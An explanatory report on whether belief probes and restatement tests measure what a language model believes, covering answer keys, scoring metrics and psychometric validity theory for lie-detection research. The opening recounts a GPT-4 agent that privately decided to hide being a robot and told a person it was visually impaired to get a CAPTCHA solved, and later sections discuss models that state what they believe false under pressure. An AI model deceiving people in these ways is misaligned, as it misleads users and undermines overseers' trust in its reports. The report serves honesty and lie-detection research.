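# Do Belief Probes Measure What a Language Model Believes? Scoring Against Known Facts and Against the Model's Own Answers

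## What are belief probes and restatement tests, and what are they scored against?

A large language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. The assistants that companies build on these models usually answer questions correctly. When an answer is false, the model may lack the right information, or it may have that information and output something else. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites an example of the second case. An agent based on GPT-4 wrote in its private scratchpad that it should not reveal that it was a robot, then told a person that it was visually impaired so that the person would solve a CAPTCHA for it.

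Language models rarely flag their own false answers, so researchers look for ways to find out what a model takes to be true without relying on any single output. A belief probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a claim. A restatement test checks whether the model gives the same answer when the claim is reworded or put in another setting. Both are scored against an answer key, a list of labels that fixes which result counts as correct. The labels can come from either the facts or the model's own answers.

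### From text to activations

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes how a language model processes text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers of fixed length. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list using that list and the lists of earlier tokens. The model uses the last token's list from the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The lists computed in these layers are called the model's activations.

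Information in these models flows only forward. In "The earth is round", the activations at "The" cannot reflect any later word, but those at "round" or the full stop can reflect the whole claim. If the model computes something like a judgment of whether the sentence is true, we should therefore look for it at the end. Marks and Tegmark tested this by giving a model a prompt that ended by asking for the label of "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They replaced its activations, one position and one layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and measured how far the output moved from FALSE towards TRUE. The positions that made a difference included the last word of the statement and the punctuation mark that closes it.

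### How a linear probe works

A probe receives the activations and never sees the sentence. If h is the list of numbers at the chosen token and layer, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The logistic function σ then converts the sum, including b, to a number between 0 and 1. With h = (0.5, −1, 2), w = (1, 0.5, 1) and b = 0, the sum is 2 and p is about 0.88. In a real model, h has thousands of numbers, but p is calculated the same way.

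To fit w and b, the researcher runs the model on many labelled statements and stores h for each. The probe's penalty on each statement is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The penalty is close to zero when p is near y and grows without limit as p nears the opposite value. An optimiser adjusts w and b until the average penalty stops falling, while the language model stays unchanged. Marks and Tegmark also compute w without an optimiser, by subtracting the average activation for the false statements from the average for the true ones.

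Such a simple formula can separate true statements from false ones in many models. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from this familiar finding and offers an explanation of how the separation arises. It is harder to establish what the separation means. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe most directly learns to predict the label. If the same statements were labelled by a different rule, the same procedure would produce a different probe. Also, p is not automatically the model's own degree of confidence, because training penalises the probe, not the model, for errors in p.

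### How a restatement test works

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether Paris is the capital of France, and it says yes. In a new conversation, the researcher asks how to get from Marseille to the French capital, and the model gives directions to Paris. The model has given the same answer in different words and for a different purpose, so the test counts "Paris is the capital of France" as a belief of the model. If the model had given directions to Lyon, the test would have recorded no settled belief.

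Some versions add pressure. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question neutrally, ask it again under a threat or inside a role, compare the two answers, and follow up with "Are you sure?" They count a changed answer as a possible lie, while in the Paris example it counted as a lack of belief. The interpretations differ only because the researcher decides which setting shows the belief and which one distorts it. Researchers can get this wrong. Hopkins and colleagues concede that a prompt may change what the model believes, in which case the changed answer isn't a lie. When they had a second model review their candidate lies with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed.

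In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) use another variant. They show a model its own earlier answer in a new conversation, without the instruction that produced it, and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. They call the result reported belief because a self-report does not directly establish an internal state.

### What "belief" means here

Most of this literature uses a modest notion of belief, as a stance that the model keeps across contexts and draws on in its other answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the source of the idea of asking for directions to Paris, defines a model's belief as its answer when it is not under pressure to deceive, provided that the answer is consistent with its replies to related questions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a "default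 belief" as the stance that the ordinary helpful assistant consistently expresses when it has no incentive to lie. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses a more demanding standard, under which attributing beliefs to a model is worthwhile if one hidden quantity, inferred from some of its responses, predicts its responses to quite different requests.

Some philosophers and linguists doubt that models have beliefs even in a modest sense. Levinstein and Herrmann quote Emily Bender and colleagues, who call a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together forms of words without reference to meaning, and Murray Shanahan, who compares a model's knowledge to that of an encyclopedia, which contains facts but is not thought to make judgements. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a system trained only to predict tokens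 would have, at most, beliefs about which tokens go together.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses the goal with the means. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies, and a system that aims only to predict the next token may likewise do better if it keeps track of what is true. Their reply shows that such a system could have beliefs, but they regard whether any given model does as largely an empirical question. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly finds that two common ways of debunking claims about machine minds tend to assume what they set out to prove. We can use the working notion of belief without taking a side, as long as we leave open whether a particular score measures belief even in that sense.

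### Truth, belief and statement

Ren and colleagues distinguish the truth (T), the model's belief (B) and the model's statement (S), which are easy to confuse. They call a model accurate when B matches T and honest when S matches B. A model can be honest but inaccurate, if it reports a false belief, or accurate but dishonest, if its statement contradicts a true belief.

Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). A test that scored statements against the facts alone would have blended these two trends.

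In this report, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, whether or not it is false. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. Ren and colleagues also require that the speaker intend the receiver to accept the statement as true. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, don't require intent to deceive, but do require that the statement be false. The choice of definition matters when a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and, under pressure, names Canberra. By the definition used here, the model has lied, although its answer is correct.

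### Four answer keys

In a **fact key**, the labels come from what the experimenters know. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words so that their models could very probably tell which were true.

A **neutral-answer key** takes its labels from what the model answers when nothing in the context pushes it either way. Ren and colleagues define the belief B this way. They repeat the question and check related ones, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict.

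An **in-context answer key** uses the answers the model gives in the situation under study, including those given under pressure or instruction. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trains probes on stretches of a model's written reasoning to predict its final answer. The label is that final answer, whether or not it is correct. The probes are attention probes, which pool information over many tokens and so are slightly more complex than the formula above.

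A **filtered key** keeps only the items where the neutral answer agrees with the facts. Von Klinski and colleagues sample five answers to each question from the default assistant and discard the questions where it disagrees with the facts, to test whether detectors recover knowledge the model demonstrably has. Cooney and colleagues likewise keep only trivia questions the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

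The table applies the four keys to an imaginary model. For the poverty rate, an example from Ren and colleagues, suppose the model is writing for a politician who wants the figure denied.

| Proposition | State of the model | Fact key | Neutral-answer key | In-context answer key | Filtered key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Knows it | True | True | True | True |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | Has it wrong | False | True | True | Dropped |
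| The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. | Knows it, denies it under pressure | True | True | False | True |
| 7,919 is a prime number. | Has no settled answer | True | No label | False this time, perhaps true the next | Dropped |

All the keys give the same label for Paris, so a probe that does well on a test full of such items could be tracking truth, belief or statement. For Sydney, the facts differ from the model's belief, and for the poverty rate, the belief differs from the statement. The model has no belief about the prime number, but the fact key still supplies a label, and the in-context key records a nearly random answer.

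Filtering removes both awkward items, but on every item that remains, the fact label and the neutral answer are identical by construction. A filtered key can therefore be used to distinguish belief from statement, but not belief from truth. Even the agreement on Paris has other possible explanations, since a probe may respond to another property that true sentences tend to share. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) names coherence and likelihood as candidates for its own probes.

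A probe can be trained on one answer key and scored against another. Von Klinski and colleagues score eight probes, which earlier researchers had trained on various labels, against a single filtered key. In lie detection, the labels apply to responses instead of propositions. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief recorded in the key and as honest if it agrees with that belief.

### How the scores are reported

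One of two recurring measures is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Suppose a lie detector gives two lies the scores 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest answers 0.7 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is a perfectly inverted one. Hopkins and colleagues prefer AUROC because it does not depend on the threshold for raising an alarm.

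Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. It is the mean of two rates, the share of positive items that the detector flags and the share of negative items that it does not flag. With 90 honest answers and 10 lies, a detector that never flags anything is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, which is chance for two classes. A detector can also be above chance on AUROC but at chance on balanced accuracy. If the detector in the earlier example flagged only scores over 0.95, it would flag nothing, and its balanced accuracy would drop to 0.5 while its AUROC stayed at 0.75.

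Neither number can be interpreted without knowing which labels it was scored against. Suppose a test set contains only propositions like the one about the poverty rate, some true and some false, and the model says the opposite of what it believes about each one. Every label from the in-context statements is then the reverse of the label from the neutral answers, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 against the neutral answers has an AUROC of 0.05 against the in-context statements, even though its outputs are the same.

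## What must be shown before a score counts as a measure of belief?

A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 ranks items much as its answer key does. This does not show that the probe measures belief, because the key may record something else. Psychologists have the same problem when they test for anxiety or intelligence, which they cannot observe directly and must infer from scores. They call such attributes constructs. A test has construct validity to the degree that evidence and theory support reading its scores as a measure of the construct. Psychologists disagree about what the evidence has to establish, and the answer affects which experiments could support the claim that a probe measures belief.

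### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote for researchers who have no independent measure that settles who has an attribute. In one of their imagined examples, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating, but it doesn't show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, since it might measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that the test also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. We would expect a test of ambition to correlate with career aims, so the weak correlation counts against that reading.

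Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations. In their view, this network gives the construct its meaning, and at least some of its laws must involve things people can observe.

A small network for belief might include the following laws. A model that believes a proposition will usually affirm it when nothing in the context pushes either way, affirm it again when it is reworded, and rely on it in tasks that depend on it. A threat may change what the model states without changing what it believes, while good evidence against the proposition should change the belief. A probe gains support when its scores fit these laws. The laws about threats and evidence are especially useful together, because a good probe's score should stay the same under a threat but change in response to good evidence. Cronbach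 and Meehl make the general point that whether stable scores support a test's validity depends on the theory of the construct. They also warn that if scores differ widely between the instructions "tell the truth" and "make yourself look good to an employer", the test has limited validity as a measure of typical behaviour.

In this approach, researchers investigate the criterion too. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who shows patients a figure made of dots and treats counting the dots as a sign of compulsive rigidity. The psychologist checks this sign against a psychiatrist's ratings, but the psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be at least as good a sign as straightening a blotter. Similarly, if a probe labels a proposition true and the model's answer to a supposedly neutral prompt contradicts that label,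 the probe may be wrong, the answer may not express the model's belief, or the prompt may not have been neutral. Researchers who always attribute the disagreement to the probe are assuming that the model's answers are a valid criterion.

A theoretical network can settle such cases only for people who accept it. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist defines aggressiveness as overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence can convince one that a test of aggressiveness is valid and the other that it is not. Similarly, some researchers count whatever the assistant consistently asserts as its belief, while others require an internal state that guides its output. The two groups will interpret a probe's disagreement with the assistant's assertions in opposite ways.

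### An attribute that causes the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They conclude that validation research should study the processes through which the attribute affects the scores, not the attribute's relations to other attributes.

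*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies this definition to language models. A model may endorse the sentence "I worry about the future", and its answers to a whole questionnaire may have good statistical properties. But human anxiety presupposes things like a persistent self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current models have these. The statistics therefore don't establish what the score measures, if anything.

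Calling a probe's score a measure of belief requires evidence for both parts of the definition. The model must have a state that deserves to be called belief, and differences in that state must produce differences in the score. Overwriting the activations that the probe reads will change the score, but only trivially, because the score is computed from them. A better experiment would change the belief another way, such as by putting convincing evidence in the prompt, and check whether the score changes accordingly. The experimenter would then need an independent reason to think the belief had changed, and that reason would have to come from the other laws in the network.

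In an earlier paper, *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003) find that what it means for a score to measure something depends on the theory of measurement. If measuring means correlating, every test measures many things at once. A stricter theory, which they call a unidimensional latent variable model, requires the expected score to rise with the attribute and, once the attribute is held fixed, to depend systematically on nothing else. By this standard, among propositions that a model believes equally firmly, a belief probe's score should not depend on whether the sentence contains "not", what topic it concerns or who is supposed to be speaking. If it does, the probe is biased in the psychometric sense.

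### Where the accounts conflict

The two accounts differ most sharply when the attribute may not exist. Suppose models have no belief states, but describing them as having beliefs summarises their behaviour well. A network of successful predictions could still support using a probe to measure belief in that sense. Under the causal definition, every belief probe would be invalid, however well it predicted. Cronbach and Meehl also hold that researchers validate a principle for making inferences from a test, and that the same test can support some inferences and not others, whereas *Validity and Truth* treats validity as a property of the test itself.

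Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the network and causal accounts with a third, the inferential account, on which validation means building an argument for a particular interpretation of the scores (Michael Kane's validity argument is the best-known version). Freiesleben prefers the network account for research on language models because it avoids the causal account's strong assumptions about what exists and helps more than the inferential account in working out what a contested construct means. He grants that the inferential account will contribute more once theories of model capabilities mature and attention turns to the legal and ethical implications of the scores.

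Freiesleben writes about capabilities such as reasoning, and his argument only partly applies to belief. The meaning of belief in a language model is at least as contested, which is a reason to start with a nomological network. But a network with few links can fit several properties equally well. For example, a model that tracked what most people assert would also affirm common facts, affirm them when reworded, and rely on them in tasks. To distinguish that property from belief, researchers need cases where the two would produce different results, and they can create some of these by intervening inside the model. The network is the better guide to what "belief" means here, but the causal definition is more useful for identifying which experiments are missing.

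### How an answer key can miss the construct

The psychologist Samuel Messick described two ways a test can go wrong: it can cover too little of the construct, or its scores can vary with something outside it. The criterion a test is checked against can have the same faults, which psychologists call criterion deficiency and criterion contamination. If a company judges its sales staff by annual sales, the criterion is deficient because it leaves out whether customers come back, and contaminated because sales also depend on the wealth of each person's district.

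A fact key is contaminated by the experimenters' knowledge, because it labels the claims about 7,919 and Sydney the same way whatever the model believes. It is also deficient, because it doesn't label mistaken beliefs as beliefs, leaves out claims on which experts disagree, and has only true and false labels, which can't record degrees of confidence.

An answer key doesn't depend on what the experimenters know, but it is contaminated by everything besides belief that shapes what a model says. For an in-context key, these influences include threats, instructions and roles. A neutral prompt removes them but not the effects of training. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that companies refine their assistants with methods that make models better at telling users what they want to hear. Lin cites a study in which models agreed with both "I am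 an extrovert" and "I am an introvert", so a key could record a tendency to agree as two contradictory beliefs. Answer keys are also deficient where a model refuses to answer or represents something it does not put into words.

Filtering takes out some contamination, but it makes the key more deficient, because every false belief goes as well.

Testing on new items from the same key will not reveal contamination. If a fear of offending users affects both the training labels and the test labels, a probe that has learned to detect that fear will score well on both. Psychologists look for such shared influences with the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which compares measurements of several attributes, each made by several methods.

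Cronbach and Meehl show how to estimate contamination in a test when the contaminant is independent of the trait being measured. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. The same calculation works for a belief probe that correlates 0.40 with how likely a sentence is to occur in text, but only on a set of statements chosen so that likelihood and belief are unrelated. Ordinarily they are related, since people write many true sentences and a model learns from what they write.

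### What reliability can and cannot show

Random error lowers the agreement between a probe and its key even if the two are closely related. Classical test theory, which treats each score as a stable "true score" plus random error, gives the size of the effect:

r_observed = r_true × √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xx is the reliability of the probe, r_yy is the reliability of the key, and r_true is the correlation that would remain if neither contained random error. Random error lowers the observed correlation, an effect called attenuation. Suppose r_true is 0.80, the probe's reliability is 0.90, and the key consists of answers with a reliability of 0.60. The square root of 0.90 × 0.60 is about 0.73, so the observed correlation is about 0.59. Even if r_true were 1, the observed correlation would be only about 0.73.

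Suppose we score the same probe against a fact key instead of the model's answers. Well-established facts don't vary from one run to the next, so we set the key's reliability to 1. With r_true unchanged, the observed correlation rises from 0.59 to about 0.76. In this example the whole difference comes from noise in the answers, but a researcher could easily mistake it for evidence that the probe tracks truth more closely than it tracks the model's answers.

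Random mistakes in a key have a similar effect on balanced accuracy. For example, a probe might be right on 95% of the true items and 95% of the false ones, with equal numbers of each. If 10% of the labels are then flipped at random, the probe matches 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86 of them, and its balanced accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.86.

Lin distinguishes several kinds of reliability. Test-retest reliability is the stability of a score when the same test is repeated. A probe always returns the same number for the same activations, so its perfect test-retest reliability is uninformative. Parallel-forms reliability is the stability of a score across prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and is a harder test. Lin reports that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that researchers had attributed to GPT models.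 In other studies, trivial changes to prompt format changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

High reliability does not establish validity, since a probe that responded only to sentence length would be almost perfectly reliable. The term "true score" can obscure this, because it means only the average score a test would give over many repetitions. *Validity and Truth* points out that every test therefore measures its own true score perfectly. If we equated belief with a probe's true score, every probe would be a valid measure of belief, and each would measure a different "belief".

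Correcting a correlation for attenuation removes only the effect of random error. A contaminant shared by the probe and the key is part of both true scores, so it survives the correction and can raise the corrected correlation. Cronbach and Meehl add that high agreement among a test's own items can lower validity. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that, in research generally, even results that replicate are uninformative without valid measures.

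### Four standards for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether an internal representation counts as belief-like. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that the probe's outputs be mostly true on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. If the outputs are degrees of confidence, they should do well on a strictly proper scoring rule, a way of scoring forecasts in which people do best on average by stating their real confidence.

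Coherence requires the representation to follow the rules of logic, or the laws of probability if the representation comes in degrees. The probe should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite results for a sentence and its negation. It should also work on combined sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

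Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects. If the same direction in the activations meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers, that would count as two methods. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model could track truth differently in different subjects, but researchers could not then read its beliefs on topics where they had no labels. Marks and Tegmark found that affirmative and negated statements about cities can have different truth directions, which Herrmann and Levinstein regard as weak evidence against uniformity.

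The use requirement is that the model draws on the representation, as it would draw on a belief, when it computes its output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, someone about to go out in the rain asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation.

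Scoring against a key covers only part of this list.

| Standard | Fact key | Answer key | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Tests it, on items the model should know | Does not test it | A reason to expect the model to know the items |
| Coherence | Does not test it directly | Does not test it directly | Comparing the probe's scores on related sentences |
| Uniformity | Tests part of it, if training and test topics differ | Tests part of it, if training and test topics differ | A wide range of topics |
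| Use | Does not test it | Does not test it | Changing the representation and observing the output |

A probe's coherence can be tested without a key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a probe should not give high scores to both the claim that it is even and its denial. Coherence is a weak standard on its own because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, other properties also satisfy it, including being true in some other possible world. Dropping inconsistent answers from a neutral-answer key checks the coherence of the model's answers, but the probe can still be incoherent.

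Scoring a probe against a model's own answers doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found as a belief, because the probe may have found the answer the model is about to give. In that case, changing the representation would change the output without involving belief. The umbrella experiment is more informative than flipping a reply from "true" to "false", because the altered claim affects the recommendation only through its content. A comprehensive test is still hard to design. A model that aims to inform and a model that aims to deceive both do better with true beliefs, but they use them to produce different outputs, and researchers don't yet understand how any large model combines beliefs with whatever else guides its output.

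### Why should a belief measure agree with the truth at all?

Herrmann and Levinstein defend the accuracy standard, which requires a measure of belief to match the facts, even though beliefs can be false. They argue that the reason to attribute beliefs to a model is that true beliefs would help to explain its success. If a representation tracked truth poorly and its errors did not affect performance, calling it belief would explain nothing.

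This is a good reason to expect some accuracy, but it doesn't single out belief. A model trained to predict human text can also succeed by tracking what people usually write, including their common mistakes. Experimenters can safely put only well-settled facts in an answer key, and on those facts, what people widely assert is also true. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge this problem and consider accuracy insufficient by itself.

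They also appeal to the Principle of Charity, which the philosopher Donald Davidson used to explain how we could interpret a speaker whose language we don't know. We have to assume the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining or there are chairs in the room. Otherwise we could not connect any of the speaker's words to the world. The assumption doesn't extend to monetary policy or quantum computing, and it leaves room for many false beliefs. The accuracy standard likewise applies only to questions where we can be reasonably certain of the facts and that the model knows them.

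We could instead require a model's beliefs to be reasonable rather than true. If a model's training data contained deliberate falsehoods, it could be reasonable for the model to believe them. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this position tenable but impractical, because they think it is hard to determine which falsehoods a model should believe after training on much of the internet. They allow that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on curated or synthetic text. A probe that correctly reads such a model's beliefs could score poorly against known facts.

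Even for ordinary models, the accuracy standard relies on more than facts, because someone has to decide which items a model should know. The most direct way to find out is to ask the model. If the fact key is then restricted to items the model answers correctly (a filtered key), the model's own answers have helped choose the labels.

A better defence of starting from the facts draws on Cronbach and Meehl's account of how a test can come to be trusted over the criterion first used to validate it. Psychologists first valued the Binet intelligence scale because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments. Once other evidence supported the scale, they could accept a child's high score even if three teachers complained that the child was stupid. Similarly, researchers can use easy facts to find a candidate probe, test it against the rest of the network, and, if it passes, trust it in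 some cases where it disagrees with the facts.

On this view, a probe can also agree with the facts too well. Cronbach and Meehl note that intelligence test items should correlate with age in schoolchildren, but that an item with a correlation of 0.95 would be suspect because it would mostly measure age. Suppose a model has a definite belief about every item in a test set, and 90% of those beliefs are true. A perfect belief probe would match the fact key on 90% of items. A probe that matched it on 97% would have to disagree with the model's beliefs on at least 7%. A probe that scored exactly 90% might agree with the model on every item or on as few as 80% of them, depending on how many errors they shared.

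## What does a probe trained on known facts learn?

To train a probe on known facts, researchers usually write statements that they know to be true or false, record the model's activations at the last token of each, fit a direction that separates the two groups, and test it on statements about other topics. This gives them a classifier of true and false statements, but some researchers hope to measure belief too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal truthfulness probe as one that can detect whether the model believes a text.

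### The recipe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and general science. Roughly half were true ("Tripoli is a city in Libya") and the rest were false ("Alan Turing invented the power loom"). Levinstein and Herrmann, who later reconstructed the experiment, report that Azaria and Mitchell ran the statements through Facebook's OPT-6.7b and trained small neural networks on the activations. They trained each network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, with fairly high accuracy overall. Marks and Tegmark used linear probes and simpler statements, and found directions that carried over between topics and sentence structures.

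In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi use a typical recent version of the recipe. They take 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and set aside 478 for testing. They run the rest through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and record each layer's 4,096 activations at the closing full stop. For each layer, they then subtract the training average from the activations and fit a linear probe with no constant term. The probe's weights w are that layer's "truth direction". The probe classifies a statement as true if its activations, minus the training average, have a positive dot product with w.

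A probe must be tested on statements it wasn't trained on, because a linear probe with 4,096 weights and only 1,116 training statements can in principle fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. To check how much a probe could achieve without the model's training, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals, and tested them on other statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58. With the model's real weights, all four probes scored 1.0, so their ability to separate true statements from false ones came from what the model had learned.

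### From predicting truth to reading belief

The probe receives only activations and sorts unseen statements correctly, so the activations must carry information about which statements are true. This result alone doesn't show that the probe has found the model's beliefs, but it may have if the model believes the true statements in the training set and disbelieves the false ones.

The argument assumes that the model believes the facts used to train the probe. Where the model is mistaken, as in the Sydney example, training penalises the probe for reporting the model's belief and favours any other signal in the activations that gives the right label. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they don't match what he believes.

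The premise is also not enough, because other properties can coincide with truth in the training set. An image classifier that has only seen cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could similarly learn instead of truth, such as being true and free of negation, being true and commonly believed, or being accepted by scientists. A probe for any of these would have scored well on Azaria and Mitchell's statements. Researchers can rule out some of them with more varied statements, but the most informative statements to add would often be hard to label, such as "France is hexagonal" or a prediction about the minimum wage.

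### Negation

Negation makes a good test because researchers can label negated statements reliably. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta. On topics left out of training, the best probes classified 69% to 97% of statements correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

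| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, after broader training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

A probe that was right on 82% of the original statements and ignored "not" would get only about 18% of their negations right. These probes did better than that but worse than guessing, so they neither ignored the word nor handled it correctly. The results in the last column are more damaging, because those probes did little better than chance even after training on the original version of every negated fact in the test and on 550 negated statements about companies.

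Bao and colleagues attribute failures to transfer more to the model than to the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, using eight Llama models. The probes transferred to the negations on none of the topics for the two versions of Llama-2-7B, four for the Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B models, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. But they counted any AUROC above chance (0.5) as a success, so success on all six topics doesn't mean the probes handled negation accurately.

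What a probe learns also depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities ranked new ones almost perfectly but ranked negated ones almost entirely backwards, with an AUROC near 0. A probe that detected whether Paris and France go together but ignored "not" would produce this pattern. From the middle layers onwards, the same method gave probes that worked on both kinds of statement. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, while a direction that stays the same explained about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers the second dominated.

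This can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed only late layers. Differences between the models are a more likely cause, though the two teams also used different statements and probes. Whatever the cause, a high score on affirmative statements is weak evidence about belief unless the probe also scores well on their negations.

### Training without labels

Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid the experimenters' labels altogether. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two sentences, training minimises the average of

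(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises outputs that don't add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a penalty of only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme answers however unsure the model is, so the outputs can't be read as the model's degrees of confidence. The penalty would also be the same if the probe swapped true and false throughout.

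Burns and colleagues' probes often reached accuracies above 80%, and on average they were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. Accuracy was lower, at 62.1%, for GPT-J, the only decoder-only model they tested. In a decoder-only model, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple sentences and their negations in LLaMA 30b. The penalties were low, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. The probe had kept both penalties low by detecting the word "not". Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by standardising the activations of the two groups separately. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, but it didn't prevent the problem.

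They accept that there may be a better way to hide the negation, but they doubt it would solve the problem, because the probabilities that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1. Training without labels keeps out the experimenters' knowledge, but it also doesn't distinguish truth from other properties that meet the same condition.

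### Statements the model knows nothing about

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) objects to fact keys mainly on the grounds that experimenters' labels are a poor proxy for what a model knows. We can check on a map that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false. A model that has never encountered Bissau has no view on it, but a two-class probe must still label the statement true or false. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because either the model is unsure or the probe can't read that part of the model's activations.

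Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's remedy is a third class, "neither", for statements where the model's knowledge supports neither the claim nor its denial. They built examples from invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Standard two-class probes often confidently labelled these statements true or false, even when given a way to abstain. The researchers' method uses every token and trains separate detectors for true, false and neither. It did better on both its training topic and other topics. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which suggests that a single true-false axis is too simple.

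Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad judge probes by five validity criteria: correlation, generalisation, manipulation, locality and selectivity. Most of their main results concern the first four. Correlation requires the probe to work on new statements of the same kind, and generalisation requires it to work on other topics. Manipulation requires that shifting the activations along the probe's direction changes the model's output, and locality requires that the shift affects relevant words more than unrelated ones.

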